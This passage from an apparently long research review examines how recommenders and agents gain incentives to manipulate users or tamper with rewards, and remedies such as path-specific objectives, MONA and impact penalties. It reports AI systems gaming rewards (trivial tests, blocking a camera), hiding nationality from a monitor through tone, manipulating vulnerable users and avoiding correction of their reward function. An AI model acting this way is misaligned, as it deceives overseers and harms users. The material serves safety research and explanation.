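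A designer therefore can't classify opinions as robust or fragile without specifying the kind of influence. Passing remarks barely changed opinions about basic income, but a sustained argument changed them a great deal. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Open persuasion also works on other issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

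The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction to be discreet, whereas a system trained on users' reactions could try many approaches and keep whatever worked on each kind of user. The average effect can also be small when a few people change a lot. If 2% of users changed by 50 points and nobody else changed, the average would be 1 point. Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence of a susceptible group. The effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but this difference could be due to chance.

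Severe cases occur in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, describes about 50 in which users came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that intelligence agencies were following them, after Claude had validated these ideas. The users appeared to act on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships. In a similar number of cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Both outcomes were very rare. The first group shows why a person's final preferences are a poor standard, since most of those users expressed no regret.

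None of this shows that influencing opinions raises a chatbot's reward. Velez and colleagues did not reward their chatbot for persuading anyone. Participants in the covert group were more likely to find it biased, less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the study. If a company trains its chatbot to keep users, this kind of persuasion might lower the chatbot's reward. The incentive is likely to be stronger when the change in users makes them easier to please, as it did for Bob.

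### Whether the systems represent the link

The evidence that these systems represent their influence on people is the weakest. The agent that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained received only counts of past recommendations and clicks, so it could learn its strategy without representing users' opinions, as could the earlier recommender that kept only average clicks.

Language models learn a great deal about persuasion from their training text, so they could represent the link. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking a model from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it answered. They gave it the same user with and without the traits of a gameable user. The reasoning often expressed a willingness to manipulate the gameable version, but almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. It rarely stated a harmful motive openly.

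Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning but do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model also wrote no reasoning during training, so the ratings could not have rewarded these justifications directly. It may have learned a habit of encouraging certain users and produced a justification only when asked for one.

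*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. A model could score highly on both measures without representing the connection between them. A better test would again be to tell the model that ratings no longer depend on what the user comes to believe, and see whether it stops manipulating.

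## Objectives that leave out chosen causal paths

Nobody can say which opinions a recommender should leave its users with, and each of the obvious rules for choosing whose preferences count has a counterexample. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that designers remove the system's incentive to change users' opinions as a way to get clicks, rather than try to reward the right opinions.

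Under the proposal, users' opinions may change, and the system's own posts may change them, but the system gets no credit for the clicks that result. This differs from rewarding a recommender for keeping opinions constant, which would give it an incentive to control them, for example by hiding news that might change a user's mind.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The bandwidth that a video service uses is not delicate, because the company can put a price on it.

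They give five reasons why designers may have no usable reward for part of the state:

- There may be no ethically acceptable ranking of its possible values, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not trust themselves to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the program that computes reward, an agent that changes the program may also remove the penalty for changing it.
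- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading system to move a share price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

The recommender can gain by changing opinions even when its reward counts only clicks, so leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula is not enough. The proposal also relies on the delicate state being *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

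### The objective step by step

Farquhar and colleagues take the nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive and turn it into an objective. Let *Z* be the delicate state, *a* an action the agent is considering and *ā* a default action. The *path-specific objective* gives *a* the value

E[*U*(*Z* = *Z*(*ā*)) | do(*a*)]

This is the expected utility of taking *a* if the delicate state developed as it would have after *ā*. To calculate it, the designers

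1. choose a default action and assume a policy for the agent's later actions,
2. work out how the delicate state would develop after the default action,
3. simulate each available action, using the values from step 2 wherever another variable depends on the delicate state, and
4. have the agent take the action with the highest total utility.

The idea comes from Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which measure how much an action changes an outcome when the change can travel only along chosen paths. Here the effect equals the value above minus the expected utility of the default action. The subtracted term is the same for every *a*, so it does not affect which action is best.

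If the default in the base recommender example is the apolitical post, which leaves every user calm, the political post is worth 0.4 clicks instead of 0.64. The apolitical post is still worth 0.5, so the recommender shows it.

In the diagram, the calculation amounts to deleting every arrow that carries the action's influence into the delicate state, including arrows from other variables the action affects. By the path test, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. It also can't intend to influence that state, because Ward and colleagues proved that intention requires the same kind of path.

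The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still responds to that state. If a user is already heated when the recommender chooses, the default post leaves them heated and the political post is worth 0.8 clicks, so the recommender will show the political post.

The objective also works whether or not the agent has discovered that posts change opinions, because an agent that knows about this link gains nothing from using it.

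### Choosing the default

The choice of default action can change which posts the recommender shows. If the designers had chosen the political post as the default, the simulation would treat 60% of users as heated whatever the recommender showed. The political post would be worth 0.64 clicks and the apolitical one 0.5 (if opinions don't affect clicks on apolitical posts). The recommender would therefore show political posts and heat 60% of its users, even though it had no incentive to heat anyone.

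Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

| Method | What the simulation assumes | When it is suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy baseline | The delicate state develops as it would under a trusted policy | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | The delicate state follows a rule based on its previous value | The designers know how it tends to change naturally |
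| Fixed state | The delicate state keeps its current value | It changes little, and the designers can record it |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes. Whichever method the designers use, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive will return. If the simulation uses the values the agent's actions actually produce, the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

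These options still require choosing which of the user's preferences count. Using a fixed state means judging posts by the user's current preferences, while using a policy baseline with a passive default means judging them by the preferences the user would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues' counterexamples to these two standards therefore still apply.

### The ice cream and the river

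Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts first and the reward is 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state, and the designers use the fixed-state method.

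| Plan | Actual reward | Reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing | Path-specific value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try the short way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the person, then take the short way | 10 | −1 | 0 |

A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the same plan as if the person were still on the path afterwards. In that simulation, pushing leaves the short way blocked, so the agent takes the long way.

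The penalty would also work in this example, because the designers know exactly which act is wrong and 11 is enough to outweigh what the agent gains from it. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where they can't write such a penalty. They have to specify that the agent should not use the person's position, but they don't have to specify how bad each position is.

Suppose the person falls into the river by accident. At its next decision, the agent takes the person's current position as the fixed state, so the short way is open in the simulation too, and the agent takes it and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for pushing. The difference of 0.53 implies that it pushed the person by accident in about 5% of runs. An agent that ignored the person's position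 completely would have taken the long way even after the person fell in, and scored only about half as much after the penalty.

The agent's behaviour after an accident is acceptable only if the designers are content for the agent to benefit from accidents. The objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river, or to be careful not to push them in by mistake. If the designers want the agent to do either, they need to ask for it separately, which brings back the problem of specifying a reward.

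### Ignoring a channel

Several earlier proposals are versions of this objective with different defaults. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in which the agent's own behaviour supplies the default. The agent sets the probability of taking each action, and these probabilities determine the distribution of the ignored variable. Its choice of probabilities is optimal if every action it might take is best when that distribution is held fixed, as if the action could not affect it.

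In Taylor's example, an AI makes paperclips and has a shutdown button that it should not try to influence. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it gets 10 for having shut down immediately, 5 for having pressed the button itself before shutting down, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the button gets pressed:

| Action | Value when the AI ignores its effect on the button |
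| --- | --- |
| Shut down | 10*p* |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5*p* |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads to the button being pressed | 10(1 − *p*) |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9(1 − *p*) |

As intended, destroying the button is never optimal, but no other single action is optimal either. If the AI always made 10 paperclips, *p* would be 1 and shutting down would be better, but if it always shut down, *p* would be 0 and making paperclips would be better. The only solution is to do each half the time, so the AI often shuts down when nobody has asked it to.

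With ten steps instead of one, the AI in some solutions keeps making paperclips after someone presses the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this but did not find a stable one.

In the recommender example, a default taken from the agent's own behaviour allows both a harmless and a harmful solution. If the recommender always shows apolitical posts, users are calm and apolitical posts are best. If it always shows political posts, 60% of users are heated and political posts are best. As in the steady states described earlier, the action produces the conditions that make it look right. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring a baseline that does not depend on the agent's current policy. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, similarly makes the ignored variable artificially independent of the action, which requires assuming some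 distribution over actions.

### Freezing the standard of judgement

Rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions is a fixed-state version of the objective. Everitt and colleagues (2021) propose making these predictions with a separately trained model of the user's preferences.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the designers train it on long sessions, it may learn that users click more political posts after seeing several, and its predictions will then include the effect they wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

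*Current-reward-function optimisation* applies the same idea to an agent that can change the program that computes its reward. The agent judges all future states with the reward function it has now. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace this method to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

Freezing the reward function removes the direct path from a changed reward function to reward, but another path runs through the agent's own later choices. If the reward function changes tomorrow, the agent will then pursue something else, which is a loss as judged by the current reward function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current reward function. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct its reward function and keeps collecting rocks.

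To remove this path too, the agent can plan as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, even though this may be false. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares that change the reward function. Everitt and colleagues say it collects diamonds as intended. They prove that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive on the reward function if the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world and the reward for a state does not depend on what the reward function is at that time. The first assumption would fail if, for example, other agents could read the reward function and cooperated only with agents whose goals they liked.

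### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

Other proposals concern agents that learn their goal from feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws separately from the same policy.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose an overseer rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the overseer gives at that moment. If the feedback concerns the action taken, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If the feedback instead concerns a separately drawn action, and the agent tampers 20% of the time, ratings rise by 2 on average whichever action the overseer is rating. Work then gets 3 and tampering gets 2, so the agent learns to work. The method would fail if tampering raised the ratings for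 tampering more than those for work.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines more generally when an agent can steer what it learns about its goal. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine yields 1. If the mother is certain to recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*. A child who had to give up 5 units of reward to reach the mother would still go to her, because 10 − 5 is more than 1, even though going to her loses 5 units under either goal alone.

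A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't affect the expected result. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it does this, there is a 1/2 probability that it will be rewarded for a win by white and a 1/2 probability that it will be rewarded for a win by black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing is much easier than winning.

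The stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent learns. The child's learning process meets this requirement if the parents always agree. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to use the reward function the agent would have learned under a different, fixed policy. If that policy is to ask the father, the child's goal is whatever the father would say, even if the child asks the mother.

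In the grid world, Everitt and colleagues use a policy baseline of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it pursues diamonds from then on. The method removes the agent's reason to steer the result, but the agent still has a reason to find out what the result would have been under the baseline. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

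Farquhar and colleagues also count context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tested, as a restricted policy baseline. It weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner returns to the same environment after a certain number of steps.

### Planning in an altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a general method for designing agents that make many decisions. The designers build a world model that deliberately differs from the real world. The agent finds the action that would maximise expected utility in that model, then performs it in the real world.

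The ice-cream agent is an example of this method. In its planning world, pushing does not move the person. Before each new decision, the agent updates the planning world to match the current situation, so it notices when someone has fallen into the river. This method changes the agent's reasons for choosing its actions without changing their real consequences.

Holtman uses the method to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function, while suppressing the agent's incentive to manipulate those improvements. He also designs a safety interlock that would stop the agent before it underwent an intelligence explosion.

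An agent that plans in a false world will sometimes choose poorly in the real world. The ice-cream agent gives up 9 units of reward, as its designers wanted. But each further link they remove from the planning world also removes something the agent could have used to do its job.

### MONA: cutting paths by time

The training method *MONA* cuts paths according to when the effects occur. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action to maximise only

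immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. In the diagram, later states and rewards no longer lie on a path from the action to its utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. The designers therefore don't have to list which later states are delicate. But the agent may still have an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement, for instance by making the action look more useful than it is.

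MONA's developers at Google DeepMind compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored well in training but badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the hidden tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

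In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, even though a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never found any.

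The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ordinary model's summaries conveyed nationality and that MONA removed the reason to include it. The monitor did not cause the model to hide nationality, since the model still relied on tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

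The third setting is a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses data released with MONA and reports that agents with ordinary training cheated in this way 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA researchers also applied the method to an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

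### What the approval may depend on

The results depend on approval being a forecast. In a variant of the loan setting, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through tone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that path-specific objectives can fail this way when the part of the calculation that is supposed to be fixed depends on the action. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bid on the high reward it would produce.

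In a grid world, the researchers could compute perfect approval from a policy that solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions once.

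MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. It doesn't completely rule out longer schemes either, since an agent may set one up by accident while pursuing immediate reward. An agent trained with MONA is also likely to miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. The researchers give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

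### What the designers have to know

A path-specific objective requires the designers to know which variable to protect. Once they mark it, the calculation blocks every route from the action to that variable, including routes they have not thought of, because the simulation replaces the variable's value regardless of what caused it. But it does not block routes that bypass the variable. Suppose a recommender's designers protect political opinions but not mood, and anxious users click more. The recommender still has an incentive to make users anxious. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables. They add that deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical question, and that some, such as beliefs, are hard to observe.

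Even when the causal diagram is correct, experiments may not determine the objective's value. Suppose that half of all users return to the site the next day, whichever post they saw. Those who return become heated, and only users who both return and become heated click. If the apolitical post is the default, the value of the political post is the share of users who would return after seeing the political post and would have become heated after seeing the apolitical one.

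If the same users return after either post, that share is 0.5. If each post brings back exactly the users that the other drives away, it is 0. In both cases, an experiment would show half the users returning, becoming heated and clicking after each post. It couldn't distinguish the two cases, because each user can see only one of the posts first.

The difficulty arises because returning to the site affects clicks both through a path that the objective counts and through opinion, which it leaves out. Calculating the objective requires knowing whether the user would return after one post, for the counted path, and whether the same user would return after the other post, for the path through opinion. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when a variable lies on both kinds of path in this way. Farquhar and colleagues state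 this condition the wrong way round, but their example is correct. Such variables are common in problems with several time steps, because most of an agent's early actions affect both the delicate state and everything else.

A wrong estimate of how the delicate state would have developed does not restore the incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. It can still make the agent choose badly, as the recommender did when its default was the political post. In a simulation, designers can calculate the objective exactly by running the same simulated user twice with the same random inputs. The result holds for real users only if the simulator correctly predicts which of them would have come back.

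## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

A path-specific objective removes an agent's incentive to influence a variable, but the agent may influence it anyway. In the variant of the recommender example where calm users click political posts with probability 0.55, political posts still heat 60% of users. With the apolitical post as the default, the objective treats every user as calm, so a political post is worth 0.55 clicks, compared with 0.5 for an apolitical post. The recommender therefore shows political posts and heats 60% of its users, just like a recommender that does not know about the link.

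Carey defines a separate concept for this kind of influence. There is an *impact incentive* on a variable *W*, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[*δ*(*W* under π, *W* under π′)] > *c*

where *δ* measures the distance between two values and *c* is a positive threshold. If *δ* is 1 when a user's opinion differs from what it would have been under the baseline and 0 otherwise, the expected distance in the example is 0.6. A diagram allows an impact incentive on *W* if and only if *W* and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision. They don't have to be on the same path. Rewarding clicks predicted from users' original opinions therefore removes the instrumental control incentive on their later opinions, but an impact incentive is still possible.

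### The matchmaking example

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that the remaining influence can look just like manipulation. In their example, an AI system in a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and earns reward when the player buys things. It can pick a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys it. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent document for this technique.

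The designers try to prevent this with the remedy that Carey and colleagues proposed for the recommender. The system has to predict what the player would spend if their opinion of the weapons had stayed as it was before the match, everything else being equal. The objection is that "everything else" includes what the player learned about the game.

In one version, the shop sells a longsword for, say, 5 coins and a much flashier sword that works exactly as well for 20. The player initially knows that they are equivalent. A strong opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword leads the player to overrate it. If the player still believed the swords were equivalent, they would buy the cheaper one after either match. Both pairings are therefore worth 5 coins, and the system has no reason to prefer the manipulative one.

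The agent has no reason to avoid this influence either, because the two pairings are tied. Armstrong and Gorman note that objectives like this often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

In the other version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players have to use it differently, and a player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one. The player's knowledge and opinion now change together:

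| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns about | Player's opinion of the mace | Coins spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | Longsword | Unchanged | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Too high | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

The objective depends on the last row, which the system has to predict from the other two. If spending depends on the player's opinion in the system's model, the system predicts 5 coins and the remedy works. But a model in which spending depends on what the player has learned fits the data equally well and predicts 20 coins. Holding the opinion fixed then makes no difference, and the system still pairs the player with the mace-wielder.

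### Why more matches do not help

Every player who meets a mace-wielder gains both the new knowledge and the inflated opinion. More matches therefore add data only to the first two rows. The system cannot separate the two explanations by varying the opponents, because its choice of opponent always changes both variables.

The designers could also separate players' opinion from their knowledge, for example by showing some players the win rates of both weapons after the match. This might correct their opinion without making them forget what they had learned. But the designers would first have to realise that knowledge can stand in for opinion.

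Players may buy the mace because they have learned to use it. In that case, 20 coins is the right prediction, and the designers may not mind the pairing. But the system would make the same choice if the inflated opinion were the cause.

With enough players, the missing case may turn up occasionally, but probably only among unusual players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 players keep their original opinion after losing to a mace, and that 8 of the 10 are like the artist. The system's estimate for the missing case would then be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 coins, and it would pair everyone with a mace-wielder because of those ten players.

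Armstrong and Gorman expect learned models to lean generally towards the manipulative choice, because the knowledge that players gain from it has always accompanied high spending. They argue for this but don't test it experimentally, so it is unclear how strong the tendency would be in practice. They also point out that some counterfactuals avoid the problem. An agent can plan as if a random future event will turn out a certain way, because that event is independent of anything the agent does now, whereas a player's opinion after a match depends on what the agent does.

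### Side effect or manipulation

In the comments on the post, Everitt agreed that an agent may still influence a variable that has no control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. The concept identifies whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. To make this clearer, Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in their 2021 paper.

Armstrong replied that the danger is greater than this suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. An ordinary side effect might push opinions in any direction, but the system in the mace example reliably pushes them in the direction that goes with more spending. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

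The distinction still predicts a difference in behaviour. Suppose the system could also show an advertisement that makes players overrate the mace without teaching them how to use it. A system rewarded for actual purchases would show the advertisement if it believes that opinions drive spending, but not if it attributes spending to knowledge. This difference doesn't help a player in the original game, who ends up with the same opinion and the same mace either way.

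An example in Carey's thesis supports Armstrong's concern. A system trained by Q-learning picks actions with high estimated long-term reward. If the agent is defined as the whole system, the next state of the environment lies on a path to its reward, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is defined as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same under both definitions, and Carey warns that a harmful influence may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

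Holtman objected to how Armstrong and Gorman drew the diagram. He added an arrow between the player's knowledge and opinion, and another directly from the choice of opponent to spending, to cover other routes such as an opponent who steals the player's possessions so that the player has to replace them. In the redrawn diagram, the designers can hold both knowledge and opinion fixed, so neither can substitute for the other.

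This fixes the mace example, but only after someone has identified the substitute. Holtman also acknowledged that each extra variable the designers hold fixed makes the system worse at increasing spending. If they keep adding variables, he suggested, they might as well choose opponents at random.

Holtman gave another example in which the remedy does help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click. Users click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, and if they click it, they come to like pandas and click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. With opinions held fixed, the system assumes a 0.4 probability of a click on every panda post and expects only 0.66 clicks from five of them, so it shows cats. But Holtman noted that if every available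 post changes users' opinions, their opinions will change however the system chooses.

### Stable and unstable states

Removing an incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots, but which they can fumble with or even use as a mallet without opening.

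They also compare the distinction to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a set of files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are protected in this way against accidents but not against deliberate attack.

Proving that a state is stable is harder than proving it unstable, which takes only one example. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, because some behaviours will happen to shift it. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and has to be tested case by case. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. The basic income experiment, in which passing remarks barely moved opinions, fits this suggestion. But they also describe how this stability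 could fail if the posts that most interest a user, given their current views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender would then radicalise the user just by showing them what interests them most.

### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable.

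The recommenders still learned to predict clicks in the ordinary way. The path-specific objective changed only the score that population-based training used to select recommenders, so that a recommender got no credit for clicks that resulted from changed interests. The researchers tried three ways of estimating how interests would otherwise have developed:

- The fixed-state version kept interests at their starting values.
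- The policy baseline simulated how interests would change under random recommendations.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

Each method ran with 100 random seeds for 2,000 steps. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

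However, none of the versions stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Interests change faster when a user keeps seeing the same topic, and an accurate recommender keeps showing users the topics they like. Some of the drift therefore results from accurate recommendations, and removing an incentive doesn't prevent it.

In one setting, the simulation separates the drift caused by the incentive from the drift caused by ordinary recommendation, but it can't show how much real users would drift. It also shows why a designer who removes an incentive should compare the result with a random policy as well as with the unmodified system.

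### What happens to things the objective omits

An agent that is indifferent to a variable also has no reason to use resources to protect it. This matters most when the agent could use the same resources to earn reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world but give a system an objective that mentions only some of them. Limited resources restrict which combinations of attributes are possible. Increasing any attribute raises both people's utility and the resources used, and each attribute has a minimum value. The system keeps changing the world, and its objective either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

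If this process settles on a single state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it is one. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with utility at least *u* is *compact* (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any *u*, optimizing a continuous objective that increases in every attribute it includes but omits at least one eventually lowers utility to *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

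To see why, take the state that scores highest on the system's objective among those with utility of at least *u*. The system can improve on that score by sacrificing some of the omitted attribute, so the highest scores lie among states with utility below *u*. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a system can maximise some incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

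Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. People care about the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system's objective counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that none of the values can be negative, that the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, and that the system changes each pair equally. Utility is then:

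| | Ad revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, because the attributes in its objective were the most neglected ones. Anyone judging it by its early results would think the objective was fine. The loss is limited here because no attribute can go below zero. The theorem guarantees an arbitrarily large loss only when an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

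One proposed remedy is to make the system keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But in this example there would be no gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. Also, a path-specific objective only makes the system indifferent to the omitted attributes, which is different from keeping them constant.

Another remedy is to update the objective as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, people would stop the system at 5 each, which is the best possible state. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the corrections. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites the theorem alongside other work on limiting how strongly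 a system optimises.

The theorem applies to delicate states only to the extent that they compete for resources with what the agent is rewarded for. Community well-being competes in this way if it depends on posts that take up space in the feed. A user's political opinions may not, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect them to deteriorate.

### Penalties on impact

Designers can also penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, so that it maximises its task reward minus a weighted penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the example of an agent that takes a detour around a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The penalty outweighs the small gain from a shorter route but not the large reward for the omelette.

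Their measure of impact, *relative reachability*, depends on which states the agent could still get to. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be 1 if the agent is already at *s*, close to 1 if it can get from state *x* to state *s* quickly, and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty is the average over all states *s* of

max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

Breaking a vase cuts the agent off from every state in which that vase is whole. Breaking a hundred vases cuts off more states and incurs a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. Under that measure, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

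*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is

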